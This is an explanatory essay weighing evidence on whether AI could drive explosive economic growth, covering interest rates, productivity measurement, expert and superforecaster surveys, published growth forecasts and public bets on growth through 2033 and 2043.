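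In July the lab described the ten-year rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. A rate at that level could reflect a modest expectation of faster growth, but also larger government deficits, heavy corporate borrowing to build data centres, or retired people spending their savings. Borrowing to build data centres would link the rise to AI without implying that anyone expected explosive growth. Fear of an AI catastrophe would also raise interest rates, because people who think they might not live to spend their savings have less reason to save.

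The simple rule also predicts the level of interest rates poorly. It gives 3% for steady growth, but the real yield on ten-year American government bonds was below zero for most of 2020 and 2021. Forces that can move the rate by three points could easily hide a change of a few tenths of a point.

In his draft, Nordhaus predicts the opposite, that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. He follows John Maynard Keynes, who imagined capital becoming so plentiful that it earned almost nothing. But Nordhaus notes that Keynes's scenario requires a σ below 1, and his own model needs one above 1. In the late stages of his model, each unit of capital produces 10% more every year, so its return should rise. The lab's prediction therefore fits this kind of explosion better.

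### Could the statistics be missing the growth?

The accuracy of productivity figures depends on the accuracy of price statistics. If a new phone costs the same as last year's but is twice as good, statisticians should record a fall in price and a rise in real output. If they miss the improvement, they understate growth. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing a productivity boom that nobody had a good way to measure.

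Nordhaus accepts that official statistics miss some improvements in products. When he wrote, American statisticians made no explicit adjustment for better mobile phones. He estimates that the camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and took pictures as good as those from a separate camera costing $100 to $200. By his rough calculation, the additional photographs people were taking were worth about $25 billion a year.

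Errors in measuring business technology are less of a problem. If an airline buys software that is much better than the statistics show, it carries more passengers with the same planes and staff, and its measured productivity rises. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, so most hidden progress should have raised measured productivity in other industries, but Nordhaus found no such pattern. Productivity grew by 7.6% a year in computers and electronics between 1987 and 2014, but by less than 3% in every other industry he lists. Even in computers and electronics, growth fell from 11% a year before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

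That leaves products that consumers buy directly, which came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus takes an extreme case in which statisticians understate the improvement in these products by 10 percentage points a year. His draft says this would hide 0.025 points of annual productivity growth, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points, a quarter of the productivity growth measured for 2000–2014. Correcting the understatement would raise measured growth, but it would still be far from explosive. The understatement could hide an acceleration only if it grew each year.

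Free services are harder to account for because this calculation weights each product by what people spend on it. If an AI system gives good medical advice for free, its weight is zero, however much the advice is worth. It could also reduce measured output by replacing paid visits to a doctor. The Stanford lab plans to cover some of these benefits with a separate project called GDP-B. For now, the lab's output indicators are much more likely to miss a large improvement in people's lives than a boom in factories, power stations and robots.

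### How much warning the tests could give

In MeriTalk SLG's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform*, the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warns against relying on lagging indicators. Yet most of the tracker's indicators are lagging, because the lab chose direct measures of economic impact over leading indicators, which it considers more speculative. This choice makes false alarms less likely but means any warning comes later.

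Stronger feedback gives a shorter warning. Suppose again that unrelated shocks typically move each year's growth by one percentage point, and that growth was 2% in 2010. Growth would then have to reach about 3.6% to count as strong evidence. On the path to 2066, it reaches that level in 2044, 22 years before the singularity. On the steeper path, where growth reaches 30% in 2040 and output becomes infinite in 2041, it does so in about 2033, eight years before the singularity. One unusually good or bad year could move either date considerably.

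A negative result rules out an explosion that is already well under way. On a hyperbolic path with growth below 3% today, the singularity is at least 27 years away if Φ is 2.25 and at least eight years away if Φ is 5. If the feedback hasn't started, today's growth rate doesn't set a minimum time to the singularity.

Nordhaus's results count most heavily against his own mechanism, in which steadily improving computers gradually replace workers throughout the economy. In that model, productivity growth rises from the first decade, but the data up to 2014 show no such rise. The results are much weaker evidence about AI that automates research, because research could speed up long before national output did.

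Nordhaus recognises that full automation would differ from earlier technology, and compares it to removing pilots from planes. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, which looks like an ordinary gain in productivity. Once planes need no pilot, the number of pilots no longer limits how many can fly. Statistics collected while planes went from two pilots to one would be little help in predicting when they would need none.

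## What economists and forecasters expect

Statistics from an economy that depends on workers may be a poor guide to one that doesn't, so many people turn to expert judgement instead. Most economists and forecasters expect AI to improve greatly by 2030 but raise growth only slightly. Forecasts of double-digit growth come mainly from people at AI companies.

### A survey of five groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of five groups on how AI would affect the American economy. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* lists 69 economists, 27 AI industry specialists, 25 AI policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary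 of the same title.

The median respondent in every group expects US output to grow by 2.5% a year. That is already fairly optimistic, since government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

Karger and colleagues also described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked what would happen to the economy under each. AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. The descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. The first two growth effects in the table come from Klement's account.

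| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2030 | Does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days; robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks; robots can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
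| Effect on growth | Almost none, in every group | 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year over five years, in every group | Growth of 3.5% by 2050 according to economists, and about 4% according to experts as a whole |

Klement adds that only AI industry insiders expect growth above 4% even with rapid progress.

The rapid scenario is close to the full automation described in many growth models, and the economists' forecasts allowed two decades after 2030 for its effects to spread. They still forecast growth no faster than America's in the years after the Second World War. Growth is already 5% in 2050 on the illustrative path to a singularity in 2066, so the median economist expects less growth than that path requires, even if AI can do nearly everything by 2030.

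For their main forecasts, the economists cited past growth rates, slow adoption, demographics, policy responses and possible infrastructure shortages. They also expected AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy.

In the rapid scenario, the share of adults in the labour force is forecast to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI accounting for about half of the fall, or ten million jobs. The whole fall would by itself reduce growth by about half a percentage point a year over 25 years, so output per worker would grow faster than the headline figure suggests.

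### Disagreement about the same AI

Karger and colleagues found that long-run growth forecasts differ mostly because people expect different economic results from the same level of AI progress. Differences in how much AI progress people expect explain only 5.2% of the forecasts' variance, a measure of how widely they spread, according to the figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). If everyone agreed on the level of AI progress, the typical gap between forecasts would shrink by about 3%, because it depends on the square root of the variance.

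This result contradicts the view, which Karger and colleagues attribute to the economist Tom Cunningham, that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. It fits better with Coey's view that the two sides differ largely over how seriously to take weak links.

But the 5.2% probably understates the importance of beliefs about AI. The scenarios describe AI's abilities only in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people could accept the same scenario for 2030 but disagree about whether AI stops improving in 2031 or improves a thousandfold by 2050, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics.

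Views also differed much less between groups than within them. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes technologists and economists as much further apart, even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different beliefs. Both findings can be right if the people who publish forecasts hold stronger views than their colleagues.

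### From human-level AI to a singularity

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May. The panel's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

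The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast for when they will agree is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Those years leave out the 20% chance that it never happens this century. Including it gives the experts roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, and moves the year with an even chance to the late 2050s. These dates are close to 2066, but they are not dates for an economic singularity. Several other things would have to happen first:

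- **Price.** AI that costs five times as much as a worker meets the definition, but firms would rarely use it to replace one.
- **Physical work.** The definition leaves out physical tasks, so machines would also have to build, repair, carry and care.
- **Quantity.** Developers would need enough chips and electricity to run AI workers in very large numbers.
- **Permission.** Governments and customers would have to let machines do the work.
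- **Feedback.** The extra output and research would have to speed up growth by more than diminishing returns slow it down.

Even if all of this were in place in 2050, growth would take time to accelerate. A singularity in 2066, 16 years later, would require a feedback strength Φ of about 4.1 if growth started at 2%, or 1.6 if automation immediately raised growth to 10%. In the earlier example where machines make the goods and do the research, the wait is 41 years, so the singularity would come in 2091, or in 2101 if robots took another ten years to catch up.

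Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

A technology can also be extremely important without causing fast growth. The panel's experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, but after farming began, world growth took thousands of years to reach even 0.03% a year.

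The forecasts also depend on how the panel's questions are worded. The AGI question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after the system appears. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, a reader raised a similar problem with a question that asked what percentage of panelists would choose each AI progress scenario in 2030. The reader argued that the answers might not be probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario needn't think it has a 30% chance of happening.

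### The range of growth forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025. They range from 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points in Epoch AI's GATE model. Twelve are 2.8 points or lower, including those by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The other two are 18 and 30 points.

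| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Firms eventually automate 23% of exposed tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Baily and colleagues | 2.8 | AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation |
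| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Full automation within 20 years |
| GATE | 30 | Computing power automates most tasks within two decades |

The two highest figures seem to be total growth rates rather than additions to normal growth, but subtracting two or three percentage points would not close the gap.

Many of the low forecasts multiply the share of work that AI affects by the productivity gain on that work. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects 4.6% of tasks and cuts their labour costs by 27%. After allowing for non-labour costs, he gets a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years. Baily and colleagues assume that cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy and becomes 30% more productive, which gives a gain of 18%. Their result is 25 times as large because the affected share is 13 times as large and the average gain on it is about twice as large. Neither calculation includes a feedback loop that could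 produce a singularity, although Baily and colleagues separately add a percentage point a year for faster innovation.

In October 2026, Acemoglu expected AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years, according to Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'*. Business executives are more hopeful. The economist Nick Bloom and his coauthors surveyed 6,000 executives, who expect AI to double productivity growth over the next three years, after little effect in the last three, according to a summary from Princeton (2026).

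The tech executive Elon Musk has given very different forecasts. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. In September 2026, The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reported his guess that AI would roughly double American growth from 2% to 4% in 2027, or "maybe even more".

### Moll and Imas against double-digit growth

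The economists Moll and Imas (2026) answer the question in their title, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, with "probably not". They name several people who expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner allows for 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

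Moll and Imas agree that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but they argue that economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

They start by considering how wealthy people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. Doubling the economy in 15 years takes average growth of 4.7% a year, while growing it tenfold takes 16.6%. At the higher rate, it would be 100 times its starting size after 30 years. If growth is only 2% a year for the first five years, the economy would have to grow about 25% a year for the next ten to be ten times its starting size by year 15.

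This is a useful check on intuition but weak evidence. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year over four decades as it caught up with richer countries, and an economy growing at that rate nearly quadruples in 15 years. The check also uses average growth, but an accelerating economy can be growing very fast by the end of the period without having become much larger. If growth were 4% a year for twelve years and then 7%, 10% and 15% in the next three, output after 15 years would be only about 2.2 times its starting level.

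Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace workers. They then list five assumptions that they think must all hold in practice:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value.
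- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second assumption is about weak links, the goods and services whose slow growth holds back total growth. Suppose automated goods make up half of all spending and their output grows by 20% a year, while output of everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is then 11%. If automated goods become so cheap that their share of spending falls to a fifth, total growth falls to 5.6%. Moll and Imas's examples of weak links are messy jobs, services people value for the human contact, and scarce physical inputs.

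The third assumption would fail if workers lost their income and nobody replaced their spending. Imas quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that the people who depend on jobs are also the people who buy the products. The problem isn't inevitable, because owners of machines could spend or invest the money instead, and governments could tax and redistribute it.

A cyberattack that destroyed part of the economy would lower growth temporarily, but attacks would have to recur or keep getting worse to prevent fast growth for 15 years.

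The last assumption is the least convincing requirement. Machines that build other machines can produce double-digit growth without any advance in technology if their owners reinvest enough. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% in 2030 with almost no contribution from faster research. Moll and Imas cite this scenario as an unlikely route to double-digit growth.

Moll and Imas make a good case that double-digit growth is not the natural result of better AI, but their list of five conditions doesn't by itself justify "extremely unlikely". If each condition had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 8%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because AI able to automate the whole economy quickly would probably be good at research too. The odds are also higher if any of the conditions isn't necessary.

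### The case for a quicker surge

The best published answer to their argument, Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), came out more than a year before the argument itself. It used GATE to argue that growth surges more easily than economists expect, mainly because the economy doesn't have to automate everything first. Cunningham quotes two results from the model. In one, growth may pass 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks. In the other, presumably with less favourable settings, growth is 12% when AI does 40%.

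Such surges are possible even when weak links strongly limit output, because a one-time gain can come quickly. A 50% rise in output means growth of about 22% a year if it takes two years, but 2.7% a year if it takes fifteen. Moll and Imas's first assumption, that automation is fast, therefore matters more than whether it is complete.

The model also relies on enormous investment. According to Cunningham, GATE's planner would ideally have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, around four fifths of annual US output. Actual investors spent far less, which supports Moll and Imas's doubts about investment. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, says he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over ten years.

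### The 2033 wager

Moll has also bet on his view, joining Andrew Ho in an August 2026 wager against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if real US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier.

Comparing output per person with its earlier peak prevents a recovery from counting as a boom. If it fell by 10% and then rose by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above its old peak. The parties will use official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and count only humans as people, even if statisticians someday include AI systems in the population.

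| Bet | Fast-growth side stakes | Other side stakes |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill against Moll | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Albanie against Ho | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Cohen against Ho | $25,000 | $100,000 |

The loser will pay in August 2026 dollars, adjusted for inflation, and MacAskill's winnings would go to charity. Nobody has set money aside, so each side is trusting the other to pay.

At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. The 20% isn't a forecast by either side, since MacAskill could think the chance is 25% or 90%, and Moll could think it is 15% or nearly zero.

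The break-even chance also rises if money is worth less in a richer world. If winning means people are 30% richer than they would otherwise have been, and an extra dollar is worth proportionally less to them, a $4 prize is worth about $3.08. A bettor who keeps the winnings then needs a 25% chance to break even.

If Moll wins, that would be almost no evidence against a singularity in 2066, because growth on the illustrative path to that date is only 2.4% in 2033 and doesn't reach 15% until around 2060. If MacAskill wins, that would suggest 2066 is much too late, unless the growth came from a one-time surge.

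Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if, by the start of 2043, world output or world energy consumption in a single year exceeds its previous peak by 30%. The energy condition could capture a physical boom that output statistics missed. But the 2066 path doesn't reach 30% growth until 2063, so 2066 would still be possible if Sanders won this bet too.

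### How much to trust these judgements

Most of these forecasts end well before 2066. Karger and colleagues asked about 2030 and 2050, and Moll and Imas look 10 to 15 years ahead. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports Gad Levanon's forecast of 3% to 4% annual growth through 2031, assuming no recession. On a hyperbolic path, most of the acceleration comes in the last few years, so a forecast that is right about 2050 could still miss the acceleration after it.

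The groups also have different incentives. AI companies benefit if investors expect enormous growth, and Klement suspects that some AI experts are promoting their own business. Moll and Imas also suggest motivated reasoning, but their main explanation is that people in AI see rapid change around them and assume the rest of the economy will follow. Economists may have the opposite bias, because a forecast near the historical average is easy to defend even if it turns out wrong. Superforecasters have good records, but not at predicting this kind of change, because no large, rich economy has ever gone from 2% growth to 20%.

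Median forecasts also don't show small chances of extreme outcomes. Someone could think 2.5% growth most likely and still see a 10% chance of explosive growth. Karger and colleagues found that economists' ranges widened considerably in the rapid scenario, which suggests that economists are much less sure about growth if AI becomes very capable.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey began. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the progress the experts had expected by the end of the year.

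Yet correcting this error wouldn't change economists' growth forecasts much. Their median forecast would rise from 2.5% to about 3.5% if they became certain of rapid progress, which they now give a 14% chance. In Davidson's calculation, certainty that AI will be able to do any remote job by 2080 raises the chance of explosive growth this century to 60%. Faster AI progress alone would therefore not settle the disagreement, because the two sides expect the same technology to affect growth so differently.
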